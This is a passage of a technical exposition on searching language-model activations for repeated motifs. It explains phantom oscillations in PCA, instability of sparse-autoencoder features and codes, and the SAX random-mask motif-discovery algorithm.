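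Even without the estimate, a program can check a candidate by adding squared differences one component at a time, in order of decreasing variance, and stopping as soon as the sum exceeds the threshold. The sum can only grow, so stopping early never rejects a true motif.

### Oscillations from a random walk

PCA can also produce smooth, regular curves from data that contain no regular process. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a random walk in which each point equals the previous one plus an independent random step with mean zero. They proved that when a walk has many steps, and many more dimensions than steps, its coordinate along the kth component follows a cosine:

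y_k(t) ∝ cos(πkt/n)

Here t is the step number and n is the total number of steps. In a simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the curves closely matched this formula.

The reason is that random steps in a space of so many dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another. If each step has length 1, the squared distance between any two points is therefore close to the number of steps between them. All such walks have nearly the same table of distances, and this table determines the coordinates that PCA produces. The eigenvalues λ_k of the matrix of dot products between the centred points are proportional to the variances of the components, and the proof shows that

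λ_k ≈ 1/(2(1 − cos(πk/n)))

When n is large and k is small, this is close to n²/(π²k²). Dividing by the sum over all components gives component k a share of 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first component accounts for 61%, the first two for 76%, the first 12 for about 95%, and the first 61 for 99%. The walk has no preferred direction, even though these shares look like strong evidence of a simple process in a few dimensions.

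The first component is half a cosine wave, which moves steadily from one extreme to the other. The second moves from one extreme to the other and back. Plotting two components against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the shape traced by two oscillations at right angles. If the steps also have a constant drift, the first component follows the drift and the rest behave like those of an ordinary random walk.

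These oscillations can produce false motifs if a researcher searches each component separately. In a walk of 1,000 unit steps, the fourth component has a period of 500 steps, so the windows starting at steps 100 and 600 match almost perfectly in that component, but their squared distance in the full space is about 500 per token.

Searching the leading components together largely avoids this error. The first three keep about 455 of the 500, but the first alone contributes 322, so removing it would bring these windows much closer together. Researchers sometimes remove the first component to limit massive activations. If they fit PCA to a single slowly drifting text, they may instead remove the main difference between the text's beginning and end. Whitening also increases the risk, because it gives the later oscillations as much weight as the first component.

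### Smooth signals and small delays

PCA can also produce these patterns from data other than random walks. Shinn (2023) showed in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* that oscillating components also arise from signals that vary smoothly in time or space, and from copies of a brief signal shifted in time. Dyer and Kording (2023) point out in a commentary on this work, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, that very different datasets can therefore have similar components, which makes it hard to infer what produced the components.

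A blog post by Konstantin (2012) shows that PCA can produce sine and cosine waves from a sequence that does not oscillate. It takes a sequence of 50 random levels, each held for five steps, and applies PCA to 1,000 copies shifted by random amounts. Because every shift is equally likely, the covariance between two positions depends only on the gap between them, and the principal components of any such covariance are sine and cosine waves.

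An earlier version of Kobak and colleagues' paper, *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas* (2014), shows how small delays create an extra component. Suppose a group of neurons all follow one bell-shaped signal z(t), and neuron i responds with strength a_i. Their joint activity then lies along a single direction. If neuron i also has a small time shift τ_i, a Taylor expansion gives

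a_i z(t + τ_i) ≈ a_i z(t) + a_i τ_i z′(t)

The second term adds a direction with entries a_i τ_i, along which the activity follows the derivative z′. PCA therefore finds a second component that resembles the derivative of the first. For a Gaussian bell of width w, with shifts that average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.2w, this component has about 2% as much variance as the first. In recordings from monkeys performing a memory task, the second and third decision components resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading one. According to the paper, these are likely artefacts, because the neurons came from different recording sessions and their timing may not have lined up exactly.

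All units in a layer of a language model share the same token positions, so misaligned recordings cannot cause an extra component. Different units may still respond to the same event after different delays, in which case the extra component would describe real activity but would not be evidence of a second process. The Taylor expansion requires signals that change little over the length of a delay, but activations may change greatly from one token to the next.

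*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes how to recognise phantom oscillations. In these, each principal component has its own frequency, and components with lower frequencies hold more variance. A component that departs from this pattern is better evidence of structure than one that fits it, although a real process can also produce smooth curves.

### How far this applies to activations

Activation vectors depend on earlier text, so the vectors of successive tokens are not independent. Lubana and colleagues found that the vectors of the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in a token's vector. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the signal along a feature's direction fades more slowly in natural documents than in shuffled ones. But neither result implies that consecutive vectors are close together. Lubana and colleagues projected each vector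 onto the span of the earlier ones, and a vector can lie in that span without being near any earlier vector.

Carson and Reisizadeh say the jumps between successive sentences are orders of magnitude larger than those between successive tokens, which would suggest that activations move slowly from token to token. This probably overstates the difference, because the jump across a sentence cannot exceed the sum of the jumps between its tokens. For sentences of 20 tokens, the average jump between sentences can be at most 20 times the average jump between tokens.

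A better model for activations may be a walk that is pulled back towards an average. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also analysed this case:

x(t) = (1 − α)x(t − 1) + random step

The components are still oscillations, but a stronger pull α spreads the variance over more of them. The correlation between successive vectors is about 1 − α. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the first component would hold about 20% of the variance at a correlation of 0.99, 2% at 0.9 and 0.3% at 0.5. A researcher can measure this correlation in the centred activations before fitting PCA.

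Carson and Reisizadeh's sentence vectors appear to be far from a pure random walk. A single linear rule explained about 51% of the variance in the next vector, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7 in this model. Their 40 components also held only about half the variance, but Carson and Reisizadeh pooled many trajectories, which would spread the variance of random walks too.

The proof for a random walk assumes many more dimensions than steps. This is roughly true of a 1,000-token text in a model with a width of 4,096, if the changes between tokens use most of those dimensions. A longer text does not necessarily avoid the problem, because the leading components describe slow drift over the whole walk and so keep much the same shape even when there are more steps than dimensions.

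Pooling texts works better because separate walks drift in different directions. With 100 independent walks of equal length, the first component would hold about 0.6% of the pooled variance instead of 61%. The first 100 components could still be mostly the drift directions of individual texts, so the number of texts should be much larger than k. A thousand documents of 1,000 tokens are a safer sample than one document of a million tokens.

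A small number of components can be hard to interpret. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) adjusted one input vector until a language model could reproduce a passage's first token from it, then its first two, and so on, producing a trajectory of input vectors. Covering 99% of a trajectory's variance took an average of 83 components for Llama 3.1 8B, 50 for Pythia-1.4B, 33 for SmolLM2-1.7B and 31 for Gemma 3 4B. These numbers are small compared with the models' widths, but a random walk with equal steps needs only 61. They also found that the path alternates between small movements and occasional large ones, and a few large steps can reduce the number of components further. They note that the path taken is what has low dimension, not the set of possible solutions, which are often nearly perpendicular to one another.

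Independent evidence can show whether a feature of a PCA plot is real. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used PCA to follow how transformers changed during training and found turning points in the resulting curves. Random processes can also produce turning points, so the paper treats them as meaningful only where they coincide with changes in the models' error on unfamiliar data.

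The text itself can provide evidence of repetition. *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (2026) plotted sentence embeddings, which represent each sentence as a single vector, along two principal components. The plots contained clusters of repeated identical sentences, and the paper cautions that other repetitions may be hidden in the remaining 766 dimensions. The projection always puts identical sentences at the same point, but it can put different sentences there too, which makes the repetition hard to see. *Representations in Motion* (2026) avoids this problem in its measurements of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by using PCA only for plots and computing all similarities from the full activation vectors.

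## Searching in sparse-autoencoder features

PCA describes every token with the same k directions, whereas a sparse autoencoder uses a different few of its thousands of directions for each token. It can therefore keep details that occur in only a handful of passages and that PCA would discard. But the selection can change abruptly, so two nearly identical activation vectors can receive quite different features. A search that compares features can then miss a motif even when the activations match almost perfectly.

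### Encoding a token

An SAE with F features first computes a score for each feature from the activation vector x:

v = Wx + b

Here W is the F × d encoder matrix and b is a list of F offsets. A sparsity rule sets most of the scores to zero, which leaves the code z. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector:

x̂ = Dz + c

Each column of D is a direction in activation space, usually of length 1, and z gives the amount of each direction to add. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make the squared error |x − x̂|² small. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compare several sparsity rules, including these three:

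- ReLU keeps every positive score, and a penalty during training keeps the number of positive scores low.
- TopK keeps the k largest scores, and sets any of these that are negative to zero.
- JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature and keeps the scores above it.

A variant called BatchTopK applies the TopK limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active features than others.

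A sparse autoencoder's code is usually longer than the activation vector. With 131,072 features and an activation width of 4,096, the code has 32 times as many coordinates, so any saving comes from sparsity. The squared distance between two codes is |z₁|² + |z₂|² − 2z₁·z₂, and only features active at both tokens contribute to the dot product. With 64 active features per token, the dot product takes at most 64 multiplications, the number needed for vectors randomly projected to 64 dimensions, plus the work of finding the shared features.

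An index that lists the tokens at which each feature is active can reduce the work further. If 16,384 features were equally common and independent, two tokens with 64 active features each would share 64²/16,384 = 0.25 features on average. Real features differ greatly in frequency, and a single feature active at half of all tokens would add another 0.25 shared features per pair, doubling the work.

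### Distances between codes

Two close codes always have close reconstructions. If s is the largest singular value of D, then

|x̂₁ − x̂₂| ≤ s|z₁ − z₂|

The bound can be loose. If the columns of D have length 1, the squared singular values of D add up to F. At most d of them are non-zero, so s is at least √(F/d), which is 5.7 for the dictionary of 131,072 features.

Two distant codes can also have close reconstructions, because a dictionary with more features than dimensions offers many ways to build the same vector. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, give a condition that rules this out. It requires

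(1 − δ)|z|² ≤ |Dz|² ≤ (1 + δ)|z|²

for every z built from the features active at any two tokens. The difference between two codes is such a z, so δ plays the same role as the distortion ε of a random projection. They measured how well an SAE with 4,096 features and 40 active per token satisfied the condition on Pythia-160M. The eigenvalues that determine δ had an average squared deviation from 1 of 0.183, so δ must be at least √0.183, or 0.43. At that value, a ranking by code distance is guaranteed to match a ranking by reconstruction distance only for pairs whose squared distances differ by a factor of more than 2.5. Nelson and colleagues deliberately tested combinations of features likely to overlap, so typical pairs may do better.

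Whether close activations have close codes depends on the sparsity rule. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes ReLU as moving the scores to the nearest list of non-negative numbers, and TopK as moving them to the nearest such list with at most k non-zero entries. The non-negative lists form a convex set, and moving two points to their nearest points in a convex set never increases the distance between them. With ReLU, the distance between two codes is therefore at most the largest singular value of W times the distance between the activations. TopK has no such limit because the lists with at most k non-zero entries do not form a convex set.

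Suppose two tokens have the scores (3.00, 1.01, 1.00) and (3.00, 1.00, 1.01), which differ by 0.014. The rules treat them as follows:

| Sparsity rule | First code | Second code | Distance | Active features shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (3.00, 1.01, 1.00) | (3.00, 1.00, 1.01) | 0.014 | 3 of 3 |
| TopK, k = 2 | (3.00, 1.01, 0) | (3.00, 0, 1.01) | 1.43 | 1 of 3 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds at 0.5 | (3.00, 1.01, 1.00) | (3.00, 1.00, 1.01) | 0.014 | 3 of 3 |
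| JumpReLU, thresholds at 1.005 | (3.00, 1.01, 0) | (3.00, 0, 1.01) | 1.43 | 1 of 3 |

TopK makes the codes about 100 times as far apart as the scores. JumpReLU does the same when a score crosses its threshold, but a feature's threshold does not depend on the other features' scores.

The opposite error is also possible. The scores (3.00, 1.01, 1.00) and (3.00, 1.01, −5.00) are 6 apart but have the same TopK code, so a search over the codes would return them as a perfect match.

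A more elaborate encoder would not necessarily make codes more stable, because the ideal codes it tries to approximate can be unstable themselves. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) analyses these ideal codes, which minimise reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the code's entries. As features become more alike, a small change in the activation can produce an ever larger change in the ideal code. Adding a penalty of weight λ on the code's squared length limits the distance between two ideal codes to the distance between their activations divided by √(8λ).

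### Switching between features

Abrupt changes of this kind also occur in trained SAEs. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recorded which of the features active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase of it. In a TopK SAE on layer 8 of GPT-2, 94.1% of the active features closest to the cutoff were inactive on the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

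They then trained SAEs with three dictionary sizes and three values of k. Dictionary size hardly mattered, but raising k made rare features (those active at 0.5% to 5% of tokens) less reliable:

| Active features per token, k | Chance that a rare feature survives a paraphrase | Inputs with the kth and next scores less than 0.01 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% | 10% |
| 64 | 59.1% | 27% |
| 128 | 49.7% | 54% |

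Reconstruction improved over the same range, so selecting an SAE for the lowest error would favour the one with the least reliable rare features. Extra training to keep features ranked above their closest competitors raised the survival rate of rare features by 8.8 percentage points, with little change in reconstruction.

A paraphrase changes the activations much more than the example above does, and a feature that detects a particular word should disappear when the word does. These rates therefore overstate how often features switch on or off between two windows that are close in activation space. The link with the cutoff is better evidence because it shows which features a small change is likely to turn off.

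A large k leaves many features with nearly equal scores around the cutoff, but a small k can also force the SAE to switch features. Any fixed set of k features can only reconstruct points on a flat patch of at most k dimensions. Lubana and colleagues prove that if activations lie on a smooth surface of at least k dimensions, an SAE with low error must use different sets of features for some points that are arbitrarily close together. Because the dimension of activations rises through a text, switching may become more common at later positions.

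### Comparing windows of codes

A search can compare two codes by their Euclidean distance, by their cosine similarity, by the overlap of their active features, or by the distance between their reconstructions. Suppose a dictionary has three features. The first is perpendicular to the other two, which have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with each other. The code P = (3, 1, 0) compares with three others as follows:

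| Code compared with P | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Overlap of active features | Distance between reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 1) | 1.41 | 0.90 | 1/3 | 0.45 |
| (1, 3, 0) | 2.83 | 0.60 | 1 | 2.83 |
| (6, 2, 0) | 3.16 | 1.00 | 1 | 3.16 |

Euclidean distance treats all features as equally different, so it exaggerates the effect of replacing a feature with a near-synonym. Cosine similarity does the same and also ignores the overall strength of the code, which makes (6, 2, 0) a perfect match for P. Overlap ignores feature strengths, so it cannot distinguish (1, 3, 0) from (6, 2, 0). Features active at most tokens also raise the overlap between unrelated passages. Giving rare features more weight would reduce that effect, but Huang and colleagues found rare features to be the least reliable.

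To compare windows, a program can sum any of these measures over the aligned tokens and still reuse calculations along diagonals. The distance between reconstructions handles near-synonyms correctly, but it requires vectors of the original width, so it saves no computation and is more useful for checking individual pairs. If two windows have distant codes but close reconstructions, the SAE has probably switched between similar features.

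All four measures omit the reconstruction error e = x − x̂. Let E₁ and E₂ be the lengths of the vectors formed by concatenating the errors in each of two windows. By the triangle inequality, the full-space distance D between the windows and the distance D̂ between their reconstructions differ by at most E₁ + E₂. A filter that keeps every pair with D̂ ≤ R + E₁ + E₂ therefore cannot miss a motif whose windows satisfy D ≤ R.

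In practice, the errors are often too large for this filter to reject many pairs. A TopK SAE that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2 explained 89.2% of the variance with 64 active features. For this SAE, E₁ + E₂ is about 0.46T, where T is the typical distance between unrelated windows. To find motifs within T/2, the filter has to accept reconstruction distances up to 0.96T. Unrelated reconstructions are typically about 0.94T apart, so most of them pass. A filter for motifs within T/5 would accept distances up to 0.66T and could still reject many pairs.

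### What the reconstruction leaves out

The reconstruction error contains information that depends on the preceding text. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* tested whether features active a few tokens earlier could improve the reconstruction of the current token. These earlier features removed part of the error in natural documents, but not when they came from documents assembled from unrelated sentences. The information in the error might be exactly what two related passages have in common.

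Two SAEs with the same average error can also lose different information. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, studies this using linear readouts, which predict some property of each token from a weighted sum of its activations. If the rows of X are n activation vectors, the best predictions of a list of targets y are K_X y, where

K_X = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ

and λ sets the penalty on large weights. Fitting new readouts to the reconstructions X̂ gives a second matrix of the same form. The difference between the two matrices shows which properties become harder or easier to predict. Deshpande proves that two reconstructions can have equal squared error and equal sparsity even though each preserves a readout that the other distorts.

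Deshpande then trained SAEs to keep both this difference and the squared error small. On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the distortion of readouts fell by 10.6% to 11.4% in three pairs of runs, and reconstruction error fell very slightly. The reduction in distortion was an average over many possible readouts, and some readouts became more distorted. In a test on Pythia, probes limited to a few features showed no improvement, so the benefit may not extend to searches that compare codes.

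The method has a direct connection to motif search. The two matrices are identical only if XXᵀ = X̂X̂ᵀ, which means that all dot products between tokens, and hence all distances, are the same. An SAE that achieved this would preserve every motif in the batch. A partial improvement promises less, because the method weights directions differently from Euclidean distance. For a direction with singular value σ in X, leaving it out of the reconstruction costs σ² in squared error, but only

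(σ²/(σ² + nλ))²

in the readout measure when the other directions stay unchanged. With nλ = 1, losing a direction with σ² = 100 costs ten times as much squared error as losing one with σ² = 10, but only 1.2 times as much in the readout measure. An SAE trained this way may preserve weak but useful directions better and still return the wrong closest pair.

### Training the dictionary again

Training a second SAE on the same data can produce a substantially different dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed, which sets the initial weights. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one, once by their encoder vectors and once by their decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

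In an SAE with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, 30% of features were shared, compared with 42% in one with 32,000 features for Pythia-160M. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the others. Larger dictionaries and larger values of k reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on GPT-2 and matched features by their decoder vectors alone. A feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The results depended on the sparsity rule:

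| Sparsity rule | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

ReLU gave the most reproducible features but the worst reconstruction. JumpReLU was close to TopK in reconstruction and had about a third as many unstable features, so it is a reasonable choice for a motif search.

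The unstable features occupy fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the main directions they span in one run also describe the unstable features of other runs well. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different runs often divide the same region of activation space in different ways. They reproduced this in artificial data by placing 20 of 100 true features in a shared plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but features from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

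Similar dictionaries do not guarantee similar codes either. Nelson and colleagues trained several TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and matched the features between each pair. The matched directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but the overlap between the features active on the same token was only 0.40, or about 23 shared features out of 40. Allowing negative entries in the codes raised the overlap to 0.63.

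Different SAE training runs can learn different features, so the search results depend on which SAE is used, although each search is consistent because the same SAE encodes both windows. Two windows may be close in one SAE's codes because a single feature covers what they share, and farther apart in another's because any of several features may represent it. The claim that a motif "consists of" certain features is even weaker, since another run may not learn those features at all.

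A researcher can test a motif by repeating the search with a second SAE and checking whether it returns windows at the same token positions. The two SAEs' features don't need to be matched, because token positions don't depend on the SAE. If the codes disagree but both pairs of reconstructions are close, the two SAEs probably represent the same region with different features. Agreement between the SAEs is still only indirect evidence for a motif in the full space, since direct evidence requires the original activations.

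Training more SAEs takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) instead predicted which features would recur across runs from six statistics of a single run. The most useful statistic was a feature's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary, and features in crowded regions were more likely to recur than isolated ones. Given one recurring and one non-recurring feature, a predictor using all six statistics ranked the recurring one higher 87% of the time. In the same experiments, on Pythia-70M, the share of features that recurred in all three runs fell from 64% at k = 64 to 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256.

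### SAEs that use token order

A standard SAE encodes each token separately and does not use the order of the tokens. Several newer designs use that order to find features that last for a whole passage, such as its subject. This seems useful for finding long repetitions, but some of these designs can make neighbouring windows look alike even when the activations differ.

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, reserve 20% of the features for high-level information and train these to be similar at adjacent tokens. Let s(i, j) be the cosine similarity between the high-level code at a token of text i and the code at the preceding token of text j, for texts in the same batch. For each text i, the extra training loss includes

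−log(exp s(i, i) / Σⱼ exp s(i, j))

This loss is small when a token's code is similar to those of neighbouring tokens and different from those of tokens in other texts. The comparison with other texts prevents the SAE from giving every token the same code.

The SAEs explained 94% of the variance on Pythia-160M and 75% on Gemma 2 2B, one percentage point less than ordinary BatchTopK SAEs. Bhalla and colleagues measured smoothness by the largest change in each feature between neighbouring tokens, divided by the change in the activations. On Gemma, the average was 0.10 for the high-level features and 0.15 for the corresponding features of an SAE trained without the extra loss. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* repeated the comparison with newly trained SAEs. The high-level features were again smoother than the rest on Gemma, but less smooth on Pythia (0.18 against 0.11).

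Persistent SAEs carry information forward explicitly. Each feature has a state h, which combines its previous state with its new activation a:

h(t) = λh(t − 1) + (1 − λ)a(t)

The decoder reconstructs the activation vector from these states. Training sets a separate λ between 0 and 0.999 for each feature, so a feature keeps a long memory only if this improves reconstruction. Most features ended up with short memories. The slowest 1% had a smoothness of 0.05 on Pythia and 0.03 on Gemma, compared with 0.15 and 0.14 for a BatchTopK SAE. The variance explained was within one percentage point of the BatchTopK SAE's. The slow features identified a passage's subject well.

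The two designs have different risks. The training objective of a temporal SAE favours directions in which neighbouring tokens already have similar values, and searching only the high-level features gives these directions more weight than searching the full activations would. Windows on the same subject can then match even if their trajectories differ in every other respect. The encoder still processes one token at a time, so it cannot make unrelated activation vectors similar by mixing them.

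A persistent state mixes past tokens into the current one, so it is smooth for any input. Even if a feature's activations were independent from token to token, its states τ tokens apart would have a correlation of λ^τ. At a separation of 32 tokens, this is 0.19 for λ = 0.95, 0.72 for λ = 0.99 and 0.97 for λ = 0.999. An exclusion zone of one 32-token window is therefore too short. For λ = 0.99, the correlation takes about 230 tokens to fall below 0.1.

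Slow features also reduce the evidence that a long window provides. If a feature hardly changes over 32 tokens, comparing all 32 provides little more evidence than comparing one, and unrelated windows can match by chance much more easily. Running the same SAE on text assembled from unrelated sentences would show how much similarity the smoothing produces by itself.

When Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated texts end to end, some high-level features from one text remained active in the next. They suggest that the language model retains earlier context, which is another reason to run each document through the model separately.

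Lubana and colleagues take the opposite approach by isolating what is new at each token. Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, uses a learned attention mechanism to predict part of the activation vector from earlier tokens. It encodes the remainder, which is perpendicular to the prediction, as sparse features. The predicted part tracked the events of a story and the correct reading of sentences that initially mislead the reader.

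Searching only the new part could miss a repetition. The first occurrence of a passage may be hard to predict, but the method can use it to predict the second, so more of the second occurrence's activation may go into the predicted part. The new parts would then differ even if the activations were nearly identical. Searching the sum of both parts avoids this, but the predicted part is not sparse, so the search loses much of the saving from sparsity.

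Chunk-level SAEs encode the average activation over a chunk of tokens rather than the activation at each token. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) averaged the activations of Qwen3.5-9B-Base over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and trained three kinds of SAE on the averages. Mean-Chunk reconstructs the average of the chunk it encodes. Cross-Chunk predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk, which favours information the two chunks share. Joint-Chunk does both.

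In a sample of 1,000 features, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk features represented a stable concept rather than a surface pattern, compared with 17.2% for a token-level BatchTopK SAE. Cross-Chunk was best at finding another passage from the same document when the two passages shared few words. The correct passage was among its first five results 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for a temporal SAE.

That result is useful for finding passages on the same subject, but a motif also depends on the order of its tokens. If one chunk contains the activation vectors A, B, C and another contains C, B, A, their averages are identical. Fixed chunks can also split two occurrences of a motif at different points. Starting a new chunk at every token avoids this, but produces many trivial matches between chunks that share most of their tokens. With Cross-Chunk, adjacent chunks may have similar codes even if they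 don't overlap, because the SAE learns to predict one from the other.

An SAE trained on averages should receive only averages. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, trained one on the average activation over each turn of a conversation. Its squared error was 9.7% of the squared length of the input for averages, but 180% for individual tokens, which is worse than replacing every vector with zero. Another SAE reconstructed averages from half its features and individual tokens from all of them, with errors of 11.6% and 16.7% respectively. A search could use the features for averages to find passages on similar subjects, then compare the token-level activations of those passages to check whether their trajectories match.

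## The Chiu, Keogh and Lonardi algorithm

Chiu, Keogh and Lonardi's *Probabilistic Discovery of Time Series Motifs* (2003) presents one of the first fast algorithms for finding motifs. The algorithm turns each window into a short word of symbols and compares words only at a few randomly chosen positions, called a coordinate mask. This is called "random projection", but it doesn't involve multiplying vectors by a random matrix. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma does not apply, because a mask only tests whether symbols are equal and doesn't estimate a distance.

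The algorithm also differs from Gaussian projection, principal components and SAEs by shortening the data along the time axis. Those methods recode the d numbers at each token and leave the number of tokens unchanged. Chiu and colleagues start with a series that has one number per step and reduce the m steps of each window to a word of w symbols, for example from 128 steps to 16 symbols.

### Masks for DNA

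The idea comes from genetics, where *Finding Motifs Using Random Projections* (Buhler and Tompa, 2002) presents a method for finding a short DNA sequence that recurs with errors. In the paper's standard test, 20 strings of 600 letters each contain one copy of an unknown 15-letter sequence, with four letters changed at random positions. Two copies can therefore differ in up to eight places. More than 5% of random 15-letter stretches also differ from a given copy in eight or fewer places, so comparing stretches directly produces many false matches.

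Buhler and Tompa's program picks seven of the 15 positions at random, called a mask, and sorts every 15-letter stretch into a bucket according to its letters at those positions. A copy lands in the same bucket as the original sequence if the mask avoids all four of its errors. The probability is the number of ways to choose seven positions from the 11 correct ones, divided by the number of ways to choose seven from all 15, or 330/6,435 = 5.1%. The program repeats this with 172 masks, which gives a 95% chance that at least one mask puts four copies in the same bucket. It then tries to reconstruct the original from every bucket with at least four stretches.

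The program found the hidden sequence in all 100 tests. On the harder problem, with 14 letters and four errors, it needed 647 masks and succeeded 86 times. Its average score on this problem was 0.71, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.02 to 0.20 for three earlier programs. Buhler and Tompa cite Johnson and Lindenstrauss as part of the theoretical background to their method, which may explain why two such different techniques share a name.

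### From numbers to words

DNA already consists of letters, but a time series has to be converted first. Chiu and colleagues use a scheme known as SAX, short for symbolic aggregate approximation. The whole algorithm has six steps:

1. Normalise each window to mean zero and standard deviation one.
2. Divide it into w equal segments and replace each segment with its average.
3. Replace each average with one of a symbols, using fixed breakpoints.
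4. Choose t of the w positions at random and put words with the same symbols at those positions into the same bucket.
5. Add one to a cell of a table, the collision matrix, for every pair of windows that share a bucket. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with new masks.
6. Compute the true distance for the pairs with the largest counts.

The breakpoints divide a normal distribution into a parts of equal probability. For four symbols they are −0.67, 0 and 0.67, so an average below −0.67 becomes "a" and one above 0.67 becomes "d". Here are three normalised windows of eight steps, each reduced to four symbols:

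| Window | Values | Segment averages | Word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6, 0.8, 0.8, 0.4, −0.4, −0.8, −0.8, −1.6 | 1.2, 0.6, −0.6, −1.2 | dcba |
| 2 | 0.2, 1.0, 1.4, 1.0, −1.0, −0.2, −1.0, −1.4 | 0.6, 1.2, −0.6, −1.2 | cdba |
| 3 | −0.8, −1.6, −0.4, −0.8, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 | −1.2, −0.6, 0.6, 1.2 | abcd |

Normalisation makes all nearly straight rising windows look alike, and all nearly straight falling ones too, so the most common motifs would be simple trends. Chiu and colleagues therefore fit a straight line to each window and leave out windows that the line fits too well. Nearly constant windows need a separate rule, because normalisation magnifies their noise. In *Experiencing SAX*, Lin, Keogh and colleagues (2007) suggest giving the middle symbol to every segment of a window whose standard deviation is below a small threshold.

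### MINDIST

Two words also give a lower bound on the distance between their windows, called MINDIST. The distance between two symbols is zero if they are the same or neighbours in the alphabet. Otherwise it is the gap between the nearest edges of their two intervals, which is 0.67 for "a" and "c" and 1.34 for "a" and "d". Then

MINDIST² = (m/w) × (the sum of the squared symbol distances)

| Pair | True squared distance | Squared distance from averages | MINDIST² |
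|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 30.1 | 28.8 | 7.2 |
| 2 and 3 | 30.1 | 27.4 | 5.4 |

Lin and colleagues prove that both steps either shrink the distance or leave it unchanged. For the averages, let μ be the average difference between the two windows over one segment of m/w steps. The sum of the squared differences over that segment equals (m/w)μ² plus the sum of the squared deviations from μ. The second term cannot be negative, so keeping only the first never increases the distance. For the symbols, two averages whose symbols are at least two letters apart have a whole interval between them, so they differ by at least the gap in the table. Averages with neighbouring symbols can lie arbitrarily close on either side of a breakpoint, so their distance has to count as zero.

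The proof does not use the normal distribution, so the bound holds for any breakpoints, although badly chosen ones make it weak. Lin and colleagues measured how close MINDIST comes to the true distance on 50 datasets, with 100,000 comparisons for each combination of word length and alphabet size. They found that small alphabets gave weak bounds, and recommend using five to eight symbols, so that each symbol fits into three bits.

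MINDIST satisfies the condition for filter-and-verify, so a search that computed it for every pair of words would miss no motif within R in normalised distance. But Chiu and colleagues use MINDIST only after finding a promising pair, to decide which other windows might belong to the same motif. They find these pairs with masks, which can miss motifs. For example, an average of 0.66 becomes "c" and one of 0.68 becomes "d", so a mask treats them as a mismatch, although MINDIST treats them as possibly equal.

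### Counting collisions

Chiu and colleagues illustrate the counting with a series of 1,000 points that contains a motif at positions 1 and 58. Each window of 16 points becomes a word of four symbols, from an alphabet of three. The table shows four of the 985 words and what two masks read from them:

| Window starts at | Word | Positions 1 and 2 | Positions 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | acba | ac | ca |
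| 2 | bcab | bc | cb |
| 58 | acca | ac | ca |
| 985 | bccc | bc | cc |

Windows 1 and 58 collide under both masks even though noise has changed the third symbol, so their cell reaches two. Windows 2 and 985 collide once by chance.

With longer words, the difference between true and accidental matches can be much larger. Suppose w = 16, a = 4 and t = 4, and the words of a true pair agree in 12 places. The pair collides if the mask uses only those 12 places. Of the 1,820 ways to choose four positions from 16, 495 meet this condition, so the probability of a collision is 495/1,820, or 27%. After 100 masks, the pair's cell holds a count of about 27. Two unrelated words with independent, equally likely symbols match at all four masked positions with probability (1/4)⁴, or 1/256, so they collide about 0.4 times in 100 masks. Ten masks are often enough to notice the true pair, because the probability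 that it hasn't collided by then is 0.73¹⁰, or about 4%.

But these averages make the search look easier than it is, because some unrelated pairs agree in 12 places by chance. The probability is only 3.8×10⁻⁵ for each pair, but a series with 1,001 windows has 500,500 pairs, so about 19 of them would collide as often as the true pair. Step 6 is essential because adding masks only gives a more precise estimate of how many symbols agree, which does not help with these pairs.

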